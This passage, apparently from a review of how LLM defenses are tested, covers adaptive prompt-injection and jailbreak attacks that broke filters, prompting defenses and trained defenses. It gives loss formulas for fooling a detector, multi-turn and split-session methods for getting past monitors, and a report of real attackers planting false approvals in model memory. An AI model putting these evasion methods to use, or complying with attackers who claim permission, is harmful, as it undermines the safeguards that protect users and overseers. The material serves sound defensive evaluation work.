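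Every attack repeated the same loop of proposing text, scoring the results, and using the promising candidates to propose better ones. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways, none of them fundamentally new, and for each defense they chose the ones they thought most likely to work. The first was GCG, the gradient attack that HarmBench's developers had trained against, which they used only on RPO. The second was reinforcement learning, in which a language model started with the method section of the paper describing the defense, proposed attacks, and was trained further on those that scored well. The third was an evolutionary search, in which one model rewrote earlier attempts and another rated the results from 1 to 10. The fourth was a contest in which more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand for $20,000 in prizes.

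Eight of the twelve defenses faced the search attack on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks and comes across planted instructions on the way. Nasr and colleagues used 80 of its scenarios. The search could query the defended system up to 800 times per scenario, and they counted the scenario as broken if any attempt worked. The static attack was a fixed template that comes with AgentDojo. The table shows seven of the eight defenses on two models:

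| Defense | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
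| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The eighth, MetaSecAlign, is itself a model. Its developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the search attack reached 96%.

The search usually needed only a few of its 800 queries. Against Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro, half of the successful searches found a working attack within 14 queries.

The choice of model can make a defense look better than it is. Nasr and colleagues report static success rates as low as 1% for the two prompting defenses, compared with over 95% for the search. But the 1% comes from testing Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model that let through only 5% of the static attacks without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting barely helped even against the static attack. The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense, so even a useless defense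 would have gotten a perfect score on that model.

The search also succeeded less often against GPT-5 Mini. Its success rate was 47% with Spotlighting and 75% without it, which looks like real protection. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search budget would break this model too, and they note that results vary a lot between runs. The drop might be partly due to chance, but it doesn't fit their broader conclusion that prompting defenses add nothing.

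Nasr and colleagues tested the remaining four defenses with the benchmarks that the developers had used. On HarmBench, the reinforcement learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. GCG reached 96% against RPO. StruQ's test only measured whether an attacker could make the model produce a fixed phrase, and the attack always did. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but Nasr and colleagues evaded it every time and made the model do the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense. Because the benchmarks differ, these rates can't be used to rank the defenses.

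### Why each family failed

The prompting defenses left the underlying weakness in place. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without the extra prompts. Prompt Sandwiching, for instance, reminds the model of the user's task, which doesn't help if the planted text makes the attacker's task look like part of the user's task. People in the competition found 178 successful attacks on Prompt Sandwiching and 265 on Spotlighting.

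As with image classifiers, training failed because the models had learned to resist the attacks in their training data, and the new attacks were different. Adversarial training of image classifiers held up only when developers generated fresh attacks against the current model throughout training, as Mądry and colleagues did. The three training defenses for language models relied on fixed or weak attacks.

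A filter is another neural network, so an attacker can search for text that fools both the filter and the main model, as Carlini and Wagner did with image detectors. In these tests the attacker could see the filter's confidence score, which a real attacker might not. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office notes, with nothing obviously harmful in them. A filter strict enough to catch them would also block many real notes. PIGuard, the most resistant of the four filters, cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. Protect AI Detector reduced task completion by the same amount but stopped far fewer attacks. Combining several filters didn't stop the attacks either.

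With the secret-knowledge defenses, the attacker didn't need to learn the secret. Against Data Sentinel, the reinforcement learning attack scored poorly at first, then found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them. The final text redefined the model's task while still letting it repeat the key. MELON relies on planted instructions having the same effect in both of its runs. On the Llama 3.3 70B model, a search with no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time because it found, by chance, texts that took effect only in the real run. With full details of the defense, the search targeted such texts and succeeded 95% of the time.

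Nasr and colleagues deliberately left out plan-then-execute systems such as CaMeL. In these systems, the agent decides what to do before it reads any untrusted material, so planted text can't change the plan. The attacks would have been bound to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. Such systems suit only some tasks, because an agent often has to read something before it knows what to do next. Still, the twelve defenses tested don't represent every approach, and the study doesn't show whether CaMeL would survive an attack designed for it.

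### Two other studies from 2025

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defenses a few months earlier and got past all of them more than half the time. The defenses included detectors, warnings in the prompt, rewording of untrusted text and additional training. The attacker had full copies of the agent and the defense, and used GCG or a related method to add an optimized string of text to the planted instruction. To beat a detector as well as the agent, the attack minimized a combined loss, or took turns between its two parts:

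$$L = \alpha L_{\text{agent}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{detector}}$$

The first term falls as the agent becomes more likely to use the tool the attacker wants. The second falls as the detector becomes more likely to classify the text as harmless, and *α* sets the relative weight of the two terms. One detector caught 61% of the plain planted instructions, but only 1% of the optimized ones aimed at the first agent and 10% of those aimed at the second.

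Part of this gain comes from optimization in general, since the original attacks had no optimized string. To separate this from the effect of targeting the defense, Zhan and colleagues tested two defenses against strings optimized without regard to the defense and strings optimized against it. When one agent was protected by a filter for unnatural text, the first kind succeeded 24% of the time and the second 76%. When the other agent was protected by a model that paraphrased the untrusted text, the rates were 8% and 54%. Targeting the defense therefore raised the success rate substantially even for an attacker who was already optimizing.

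The two agents ran on Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B, small models that are long out of date. Zhan and colleagues also tested each defense alone and only in a single exchange between user and agent.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's tests of its own models. Several of the researchers also worked on the twelve-defense study, so the two studies are not fully independent. In the main comparison, an attacker planted text in a calendar event to make Gemini 2.0 pass on the user's passport number. The team ran three automated attacks against eight defenses, first with text optimized on the undefended model and then with text optimized against each defense. They measured how often the best single text worked in conversations it had not been optimized on.

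In 16 of the 24 combinations, the adaptive attack did at least as well as the non-adaptive one. In the other eight it did worse, so it was not the best possible adaptive attack. Shi and colleagues suspect something like gradient masking, in which the defense gives the attack program a noisy signal to follow but doesn't block text developed elsewhere. Someone who had run only the adaptive attacks would have overestimated those defenses.

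Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks. A set of old attacks that had worked 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 worked only 18% of the time on the new model. But when the team ran its attack programs against Gemini 2.5 itself, one of them, TAP, succeeded 94.6% of the time in the calendar scenario. In an email scenario it succeeded 53.6% of the time, down from 99.8% on Gemini 2.0. The training nearly stopped an attack that adds random-looking text, whose success rate fell to 4.2% in the email scenario and zero in the calendar one. As with HarmBench's training against GCG, the protection depended heavily on the type of attack.

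Adaptive TAP succeeded only 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 when the developers followed the untrusted text with a simple warning not to reveal private information. With both the warning and the extra training, the rate against Gemini 2.5 was 6.2%. Shi and colleagues are cautious about this result because users sometimes want an assistant to share private information, and because the warning probably works better in their narrow test, where an attacker needs just one wrong action, than it would against a more complicated attack.

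### Replications and defenses that held in 2026

The gap between static and adaptive tests has kept appearing. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found it in defenses for agents running on Qwen3-4B, though the paper also proposes a new defense, which gave its authors a reason to show that the older ones fail.

Newer models are much harder to fool with old attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks written by people in a public competition work less than 1% of the time when replayed on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The Google DeepMind team then built an attacker from many agents that share notes and their best attempts. It got injections past even the most robust models they tested, including Gemini versions with their external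 protections switched off. Every model was less robust against more capable attacking agents. The attacker's goal was to trigger a random action unrelated to the user's request. The action was usually harmless, so a model couldn't resist the attack just by recognizing harm. This makes the test harder than AgentDojo, and the results of the two are not comparable.

The defenses that have held up best so far don't depend on the model's judgment. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets from nine defended setups. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. Application code that checked each reply before the user saw it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The online shop could use the same kind of check for its discount code. The check would also have to recognize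 disguised forms of the discount code, so the test result is only as strong as the attacker's attempts to disguise the secrets.

Other systems check an agent's actions. Progent, for example, checks each tool an agent tries to use against a list of permissions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) found that Progent reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's static attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. The researchers' adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They had not found the best attack, since an adaptive attack that does worse than a static one is a warning sign known from tests of image classifiers. They describe their test as a single small data point, with one handwritten attack template and a weak model. Permission checks seem harder to get around than a filter, because the attacker has to cause harm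 using only permitted actions. But they can't help when the harm is in the text of a reply, such as instructions for making a weapon.

Some developers have become more careful about what they claim. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training defense against prompt injection, tested the defense with an adaptive attack program. In most cases the program never succeeded even once, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper states that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and limits its claim to static attacks.

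*MINE* (2026) presents a filter that removes suspicious passages from documents and tests it against an attack designed with full knowledge of the filter. The attack succeeded 4.76% of the time on one set of documents and 23.20% on another. This test is more informative than a static one, but it covers a single attack designed by the people who built the defense, and an outside attacker would go on to try others.

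### What carries over from images to language

Some of the reasons image defenses failed also apply to language models. The defender commits to a defense first, and the attacker can then study it. A developer who keeps testing on one fixed set of attacks will also end up with a defense that suits that set. With language models, there is a further problem with a fixed set, because an attack made for one model may not work on another. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, recorded successful attacks on three models and replayed them. The attacks worked again in 67% of trials on the same model, but in only 12% on a different model. A model can therefore do well on a collection of old attacks simply because they were made for a different model.

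Other parts of the comparison do not hold. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, find and measure than attacks on image classifiers.

For images, researchers could agree that an attacker may change each color value by at most 8/255. No similar limit makes sense for a conversation, because an attacker may write anything. Without a limit, researchers have no agreed set of attacks that a defense must withstand, so they can't certify that it does. It is also unclear what should count as an attack. Someone who asks a model to repeat a harmful paragraph gets harmful output, but learns nothing and exposes no interesting weakness.

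Attacks are also harder to find. PGD can adjust a color value slightly and follow the slope, but words don't change by small amounts, and replacing one can alter the meaning of the whole message. GCG instead tests many replacements. Its standard form makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to optimize a string of only 20 tokens. Even so, people have often found better attacks by hand. Rando and colleagues point out that many successful attacks use strategies such as role-play or multi-turn conversation, which are hard to express as a formula for a program to optimize.

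It is also less clear whether an attack succeeded, because people can disagree about whether a reply is harmful, and the models often used as judges are unreliable. This is less of a problem in prompt injection, where a program can check whether the agent sent the email. That may be one reason researchers have tested injection defenses so thoroughly. It is also harder to measure how much a defense reduces a language model's performance, because the model has no single task on which to check its accuracy. And companies may update their models without notice, so a second team may not be able to repeat a test.

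These differences matter much more when an attack fails than when it succeeds. If an attack works and someone has checked the result, the defense is broken, however crude the search was. A tester learns less from a failed attack on a chatbot than from one on an image classifier, because the available attack programs are weaker and the space they have to search is larger. The record from images is therefore a reason to distrust untested defenses, but testers can't use the image methods to show that a language model defense is sound.

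Rando and colleagues also discuss reasons for more optimism about language model defenses. An image classifier has to label every picture correctly, whereas a chatbot only has to avoid certain behavior, which might be a simpler problem. Some researchers also think several imperfect safeguards together could make harm rare enough in practice. Both ideas are plausible, and the results for checks outside the model give them some support. A developer who relies on either still needs to show that their safeguards withstand an attacker who knows about them.

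### What several turns add

Nearly all the evidence above concerns single prompts or injected text. The attackers in the twelve-defense study learned from their failures, but each attempt started afresh, so the model never saw the earlier ones. Of the twelve defenses, only RPO and Circuit Breakers were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, the attacks closest to conversational manipulation.

Part of the result carries over to conversations, because someone who can send many messages can also send just one. If a single prompt breaks a defense, a conversational attacker can use that prompt, as long as the defense works the same way in both settings. But a defense that withstands every single-prompt attack may still fail against a request split over ten turns.

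Results from single prompts could make a monitor that sees the whole conversation look weaker than it is. The search attack could fail hundreds of times without consequences, but such a monitor might detect the failed attempts and end the conversation.

Jain and colleagues provide some of the best recent evidence on repeated attacks. They had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack each other in 21 scenarios, such as getting an assistant to reveal a password or accept a forged review score. A program checked each reply for a violation. The attacker kept a record of everything it had tried, but in the standard set-up the target began a new session every round. In the first round, attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time against each target. Within 15 rounds, they succeeded in 7.9% of contests against Claude, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. The rates were still rising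 when the contests ended.

More attempts mean more chances to get lucky, so the rise doesn't prove that the attackers learned anything. To test this, Jain and colleagues took three scenarios and gave the attacker 15 attempts, with or without access to its earlier ones. The attacker won 13 of 36 contests with access and none without it. The samples are small, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance, so the attacker succeeded by adapting, at least in these scenarios.

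Jain and colleagues also ran a version in which the target remembered the earlier rounds, which is closer to a real conversation. The attacker's success rate fell from 57.4% (31 of 54 contests) to 31.5% (17 of 54). When they rewrote the attacker's instructions to suit a continuous conversation, the attacker won only 8 contests. An attacker could have kept the old instructions, so 31.5% is the better estimate of the risk.

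This seems to conflict with the results of Li and colleagues, who found that gradual conversations made older models much more likely to comply. The two studies used different models and tasks, and the attackers behaved differently. Starting with harmless questions gives the model a history of helpful answers to continue, while repeated failed attacks leave a history of suspicious requests. Conversation history can therefore help either the attacker or the defender, and a test that starts a new session for every attempt can't show which effect is stronger for a particular defense.

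Jain and colleagues tested one small defense in the standard set-up, with new sessions each round. They added a paragraph telling the target to trust the original task description over later additions that contradict it. Across six scenarios, the attackers' success rate fell from 40.7% to 25.9%. In the forged review scenario, it fell from 13 successes in 45 contests to none, but in the password scenario it stayed at 18 in 45. The overall rate alone would not have shown that the paragraph did nothing to protect the password.

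The rest of the comparison between these three models involved no added defenses. Jain and colleagues also ran an open competition in which participants submitted 20 defensive set-ups, meaning the prompts and software around the model, for one model, gpt-oss-20b. Attack success rates differed by 26.5 percentage points between the strongest set-up and the weakest. In Scale AI's 2024 study, people attacked published defenses over several turns, but there is still far less evidence about how well defenses work in conversations than about how well they work against single prompts.

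## Stating what the attacker knows, sees and may do

The first step in testing whether a defense works in conversation is to write down a claim that the test could prove false. "Our assistant resists manipulation" is too vague. If a tester gets a forbidden reply on the two-hundredth message, the developer can answer that no real customer would keep going that long. If the tester logs in with a stolen employee password, the assistant fails immediately and nobody learns anything about the defense. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warn in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without a threat model, claims about a defense are often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute.

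A threat model restricts the tester as well. Carlini's team counts an attack as breaking a defense only if it stays within the limits the developer stated. An attack outside those limits can still be worth publishing, because it may show that the defense has little practical use.

Before testing starts, the developer should specify what the attacker knows, sees and may do. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies and noted that a jailbreak's success depends on the threat model, the number of attempts, the judge and the defense's settings.

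### The forbidden outcome

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* suggests starting from the developer's own rules. A usage policy might forbid people to use a model for cyberattacks, but testing the model can't refute this rule because it applies to users. The developer can turn it into a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use, then specify which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.

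Suppose the online shop now lets its assistant issue refunds. *TACT-Bench* (2026), which tests manipulation of agents that use tools, includes a scenario in which a customer tries to redirect a refund. It specifies the forbidden actions and pairs the attack with four harmless requests, since there are several legitimate ways to pay a refund. A program can check where the money went, and a defense that stops the attack by refusing everyone will fail on the harmless requests.

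If the forbidden outcome is a piece of text, the developer also has to decide how much of it the attacker must obtain to succeed. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) divided each harmful goal into parts that a judge could check separately, and set the threshold for success at 50% of the parts. A stricter threshold could only have lowered their success rates, so the claim should include the threshold.

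### Knowledge and secrets

Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defense works. The defender may still keep a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. A one-time code that the shop sends to a customer's phone meets both conditions. The wording of the system prompt is a poor secret, because attackers can often extract it and the shop would have to test any replacement.

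### Access and visible signals

Someone can know how a filter works without having a copy of it, so a threat model needs to state the attacker's access separately. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- With white-box access, the attacker has a full copy of the model, as in most of the image studies.
- With black-box access to scores, the attacker can send any input and sees the probabilities behind the output.
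- With generation-only access, the attacker sees just the final text or label.

The shop's customers have generation-only access. A defense built into a model that anyone can download has to withstand white-box attackers.

Testers with white-box access should not rely on gradient attacks alone. These attacks are still unreliable against language models, and Nasr and colleagues generally recommend attacks that work directly on text. A failed gradient attack is therefore weak evidence that a person typing messages would also fail.

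The threat model should also list what the attacker can see when an attempt fails. The assistant might refuse, show a notice that a filter blocked the message, or end the chat. Even a yes or no helps an attacker. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated attackers who could see only whether the service allowed or blocked each request. An attacker with one fixed approach succeeded 47.2% of the time, while one that used this feedback to learn which approaches got through succeeded 99.4%. The shop could replace its block notices with a vague error message, but the attacker would still find out whether the refund arrived.

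### Turns, edits and restarts

In the definition Li and colleagues use, a multi-turn jailbreak succeeds if

$$s_t \ge \tau \quad \text{for some turn } t \le N$$

where *sₜ* is the judge's score after turn *t*, *τ* is the score that counts as success and *N* is the maximum number of turns. A defense tested with *N* = 10 might fail on turn 11. The limit on turns also doesn't limit the number of messages, because an attacker may run several versions of the conversation side by side. Ten turns in each of five versions make 50 messages.

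Many chat programs let users edit an earlier message and continue from there, which removes any later refusal from the model's input. A person with developer access can often do more. If their program sends the whole conversation with every request, they can rewrite the model's earlier replies. The shop's customers can't do this, but they can start a new chat.

Restarting the chat can help an attacker considerably, since the targets in Jain and colleagues' contests were much harder to break when they retained earlier rounds. The threat model should therefore state separately what the model and the monitor retain, since a monitor can keep a record of chats that the model no longer sees. If the assistant stores notes about its users for later sessions, the threat model should also state whether an attacker can write to those notes.

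### Four ways to organize an attack

Li and colleagues sorted 45 multi-turn jailbreak methods by how the attacker organizes the harmful goal. Many methods combine two or more ways of organizing it.

| Approach | What the attacker does | What a monitor usually has to see |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue escalation | Uses earlier turns to make the forbidden request look natural | The whole conversation |
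| Strategy refinement | Keeps the same goal and plans or revises the route to it | One turn or the whole conversation, depending on the method |
| Trajectory branching | Explores several versions of the conversation and uses what each reveals | The related versions together |
| Session splitting | Gets pieces of the goal in separate sessions and combines them elsewhere | All the sessions together |

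A threat model that allows only one continuous conversation rules out session splitting and most branching. That may be reasonable for a first test, but the developer then can't claim the defense stops those attacks. The survey's experiments covered only escalation and refinement, because its authors found no suitable code for controlled tests of session splitting and branching.

### What a monitor cannot see

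The survey calls the three observation scopes turn-level, session-level and cross-session. A cross-session monitor may also link several branches of one conversation.

Suppose an attacker needs the answers to three questions, each of which honest customers also ask. A turn-level filter receives the same text from the attacker as from an honest customer, so however well its developer trained it, it can stop the attacker only by blocking honest customers too. A session-level monitor can detect that one person has asked all three questions. The turn-level filter has this limit only when the harm comes from combining the answers. If the conversation ends with the complete forbidden answer in a single reply, a filter that reads only that reply can still catch it.

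Sun and colleagues proved that the same problem arises when an attacker uses several accounts that the service can't link. Three strangers might each ask one question, or one attacker might control all three accounts. In both cases the service receives the same messages from the same accounts in the same order, so nobody can tell the two cases apart by analyzing the messages or the model's replies.

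They also calculated what protection costs in this situation. Take a single harmful task made of several pieces, and find the piece that honest users request least often. Let *D* be the number of honest requests for it that look just like the attacker's, and *B* the average number of those honest requests the service is willing to block. If the attacker gets one try, the lowest success rate any defense can achieve is

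$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right)$$

If *D* is 20, the service has to block 10 honest requests to cut the attacker's success rate to 50%, and all 20 to cut it to zero. The service does better if honest requests come from established accounts, because it can then be strict with new accounts without blocking many honest requests.

That advantage disappears if the attacker can keep trying. If piece *i* gets through with probability *rᵢ* on each independent try, and the attacker may try each piece *R* times, the chance of getting every piece is

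$$V_R = \prod_i \left[1 - (1 - r_i)^R\right]$$

If an attacker needs four pieces and each gets through half the time, the attack succeeds 6% of the time with one try per piece and 88% with five. Sun and colleagues conclude that the service needs something besides better analysis of messages, such as reliable links between accounts, a cost for opening new ones, or control over how people use the answers. A threat model should therefore state how easily an attacker can get another account.

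#### How much splitting helps

Isak and Dressman gave nine models lists of subtasks that added up to a phishing kit or an improvised weapon, and delivered each list in three ways. Attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time when all the subtasks came in one message, 26% when they came one by one in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each went to a new session. Refusals also became rarer. But splitting the subtasks made no meaningful difference against Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4, so a tester can't assume that splitting always makes an attack stronger.

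*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested an attacker who also had a weaker model with no safeguards. The weak model split a forbidden biology question into harmless-looking ones, asked a stronger model to answer them and combined the answers. With GPT-5 as the stronger model, the attacker answered 50.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 1.3% by asking directly and 18.7% with the best ordinary jailbreak. The questions were multiple choice, so some of the correct answers may have been guesses. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordinary jailbreaks did better than splitting. The GPT-5 result is still a good reason to list an attacker's other tools in the threat model.

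Both papers also propose ways to detect split attacks, assuming that the attacker keeps the same account. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes searching a wider store of past messages for related ones before judging a new message. A detector that works under one assumption about accounts may fail under another, so a claim to "detect split attacks" needs to include that assumption.

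### What attackers did in practice

Attackers also use splitting outside the laboratory. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published by Cisco Talos in August 2026, describes logs that malicious users of AI tools left on computers. Some attackers divided risky work across several sessions and files. The operators of one hacking toolkit, Hephaestus, spread each campaign over more than a dozen specialized agents, none of which had the full objective. Talos found little or no sign that the models had objected.

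Another attacker wrote into a model's persistent memory that all targets were approved in advance, so that later sessions would start from that claim. Someone else switched to a model without safeguards after the first model refused to help look for weaknesses in an app. But most often, attackers simply said they had permission, and the model complied.

The report shows that real attackers open new sessions, plant notes in memory and change models, so anyone who excludes these from a threat model should explain why. The logs came from people careless enough to leave them behind, and they don't give a success rate. Some models resisted, in one case after already supplying working tools.

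### Would a real attacker know the defense?

A test with a fully informed attacker may overstate the danger from ordinary offenders, since few customers will probably ever read a technical description of the shop's monitor. The logs partly support this, as Talos found no sophisticated techniques for tricking the models. However, the offenders often succeeded without such techniques, so their lack of expertise was not much protection.

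Attacks on MELON, the defense that runs an agent twice, show how much knowing a defense's design can help an attacker. The search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 76% of the time without full details of the design and 95% of the time with them. The failure rate therefore fell from 24% to 5%, so most of the remaining protection depended on the attacker not knowing a published design. This is one defense on one model, and the gap can be much wider, as it was for the two MNIST detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke.

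Attackers can also learn as they go. A shop's refund policy is usually public, and *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) describes an automated attacker that picks out the relevant parts of a company's policy and plans its conversation around them. Attackers learn more when they are told a message was blocked. Once somebody finds a method that works, others can copy it without understanding the defense.

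Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying attackers who don't know about the defense. That seems too strict for a shop that wants to estimate next month's losses, because most of its attackers will be uninformed. But anyone claiming that the defense itself works should assume that attackers have full knowledge of it. If the shop also tests the defense against uninformed attackers, it should report the two results separately, so that readers can see how much protection would be lost if the design leaked.

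### A threat model for the shop's assistant

Suppose the shop's assistant can look up orders and issue refunds of up to $200. The shop protects it with instructions in the system prompt and a monitor that reads each conversation. The shop might fill in its threat model like this:

| Choice | The shop's answer |
|---|---|
| Forbidden outcome | The assistant sends a refund to a card other than the one that paid, and the account holder has not confirmed the change with a one-time code. The payment log settles whether this happened. |
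| Attacker | Anyone who can use the public chat and wants money. Employees are excluded. |
| Knowledge | The refund policy, the system prompt and the full design of the monitor, but not the one-time codes. |
| Access | Text only, through the chat window. The attacker may use any other model to plan and practice. |
| Visible signals | Replies, refusals, notices that the monitor has ended a chat, and whether the money arrives. The monitor's risk scores stay hidden. |
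| Powers | Starting new chats and opening new accounts, each of which takes only an email address. The attacker can't edit messages or change the order records. |
| Length | Up to 40 turns per chat. |
| Memory | The assistant starts every chat afresh. The monitor remembers an account's blocked attempts for 30 days. |
| Splitting | The attacker may use up to ten accounts and carry anything learned in one chat into another. |
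| Observation scope | One chat, plus the record of blocked attempts on that account. The monitor can't link accounts. |
| Harmless requests | Customers who have lost a card and confirmed a new one must still get their refunds. |

Writing this down reveals a weakness, because the attacker may use ten accounts and the monitor can't link them. The shop could require a verified phone number for every account. Better still, the payment program could reject any card the account holder hasn't confirmed, which works without reading the chat.

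The shop can now claim that no attacker within these limits can get the assistant to send a refund to an unconfirmed card, and a single such refund would disprove this. An attacker who steals a customer's phone and reads the code is outside the limits, so the shop would need a separate claim and test for that attack.

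## Building an attacker that learns from the conversation

The shop's threat model allows 40 turns in a chat. A customer trying to get a refund sent to the wrong card would read each reply and decide what to try next, rather than send 40 messages written in advance. Many automated attackers also work in a loop where each reply affects the next message.

It is hard to say how much learning from the conversation helps an attacker, because an attacker with 40 turns also has 40 chances and might succeed through persistence alone. A tester needs to know whether learning or persistence led to the success, because a defense that interferes with learning may not stop an attacker who keeps trying or who learned elsewhere.

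### The five modules of an attack

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, divide the attacker into five modules, so that they can replace one and leave the others alone:

- The strategy, *π*, is the general plan for the conversation, such as a role to play or an order of topics.
- Prompt generation, *G*, turns the strategy into actual messages.
- The evaluation function, *E*, rates how far a reply has moved toward the goal.
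- Flow control, *C*, decides whether to continue, retry the current turn, go back to an earlier one or stop.
- Prompt refinement, *U*, rewrites a message when flow control asks for a retry.

One turn of the attack then has four steps:

$$q_t \sim G(\pi, x, H_{t-1}, e_{<t}; \gamma), \quad r_t = M(q_t \mid H_{t-1}), \quad e_t = E(r_t, x), \quad a_t = C(H_t, e_t)$$

Here *x* is the forbidden goal, *qₜ* is the attacker's message in turn *t*, and *rₜ* is the reply from the target model *M*. *Hₜ₋₁* is the conversation before that turn, and *Hₜ* also includes the new message and reply. The rating of the reply is *eₜ*, the earlier ratings are *e*₍<ₜ₎, and *aₜ* is the action that flow control chooses. The setting *γ* determines whether the generator plans its messages in advance or writes each one after reading the last reply. The sign ~ means that the generator works partly at random, so it may write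 something different next time. If *aₜ* is a retry, refinement replaces the message:

$$q_t \leftarrow U(q_t, e_t)$$

Suppose a test attacker wants the shop's assistant to send a refund to a card that didn't pay for the order. Its strategy is to play a customer who has lost a card, so the generator opens with a question about lost cards. The assistant explains the procedure, the evaluator rates this as slight progress, and flow control moves on. Two turns later, the assistant refuses to continue without a one-time code. The attacker can now reword the request, take the conversation in another direction, open a new chat or give up, and each choice uses a different part of its budget.

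The evaluator inside the attack should be separate from the judge that scores the test. If one model does both jobs, the attack will drift toward replies that fool that model, and the test will count them as successes. The evaluator should also use only what the threat model lets the attacker see. For the shop, that includes whether the money arrived, but not the monitor's risk score.

### Planned messages and responsive ones

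An attacker can write the whole series of messages before the conversation starts:

$$Q = (q_1, \dots, q_T) \sim G(\pi, x)$$

*T* is the number of turns. The formula doesn't include the model's replies, so the generator would write the same kind of script whether the model refused everything or nothing. A responsive generator reads *rₜ₋₁* before writing *qₜ*.

Zhang and colleagues sorted five published attacks by their modules:

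| Attack | Strategy | Messages | What guides flow control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | Fixed | Written after each reply | Refusals |
| Chain of Attack | Fixed | Planned | Similarity to the goal |
| ActorBreaker | New for each goal | Planned | Refusals |
| Foot-in-the-Door | Fixed | Planned | Refusals |
| X-Teaming | New for each goal | Written after each reply | A score for each reply |

Even the three attacks with planned messages use feedback. They react to replies by retrying or going back, and they reword messages that fail. Comparing planned and responsive attacks therefore doesn't measure the full value of feedback.

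To find out which modules matter most, Zhang and colleagues replaced one module of Crescendo at a time with its counterpart from another attack. Changing the generator made by far the biggest difference, and no other generator did as well as Crescendo's own. Refinement and flow control had moderate effects. The two attacks with responsive generators had the higher success rates, which suggests that reading replies helps. But there were only five generators, and they also differ in their instructions and in how they approach a goal.

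The researchers then combined Crescendo's generator with X-Teaming's refinement and flow control. The combination outperformed both original attacks on 19 of 21 target models. A defense that survives a few published attacks may still fail against a combination of their parts.

### A three-step example

Some arithmetic shows why feedback can matter so much. Suppose a forbidden goal takes three steps, and the model refuses each step 90% of the time. An attacker who sends three planned messages without looking at the replies succeeds only if the model accepts all three. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Ten such scripts take 30 queries and raise the chance of at least one success to about 1%:

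$$1 - (1 - 0.1^3)^{10} \approx 0.010$$

Now suppose the attacker can see which step the model refused, and may try each step up to ten times. The chance of getting past any one step is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The chance of getting past all three is

$$\left[1 - (1 - 0.1)^{10}\right]^3 \approx 0.276$$

This is about 28%, still with at most 30 queries. Sun and colleagues' formula for a task split across several accounts has the same form. Each message still has a 10% chance of working, so the improvement comes entirely from keeping the steps that worked and using the remaining tries on the one that didn't.

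The calculation assumes that tries are independent, so a refusal doesn't change the odds of the next try. It also assumes rollback, meaning that after a refusal the attacker can return to the point just before it without losing the earlier steps. Changing the rules changes the result a great deal:

| What the attacker can do | Most queries | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Send one script without seeing the replies | 3 | 0.1% |
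| Send ten scripts without seeing the replies | 30 | 1% |
| See each refusal, but start again from the first step | 30 | 2.5% |
| Retry the refused step, up to ten times per step | 30 | 28% |
| Retry the refused step, sharing all 30 tries freely among the steps | 30 | 59% |

Seeing refusals helps the attacker little here if each one sends it back to the start. The shop's customers can't edit earlier messages, so a refusal stays in the chat and may make the assistant more cautious. The last two rows differ only in flow control. A fixed limit of ten tries per step wastes the unused tries when a step succeeds early.

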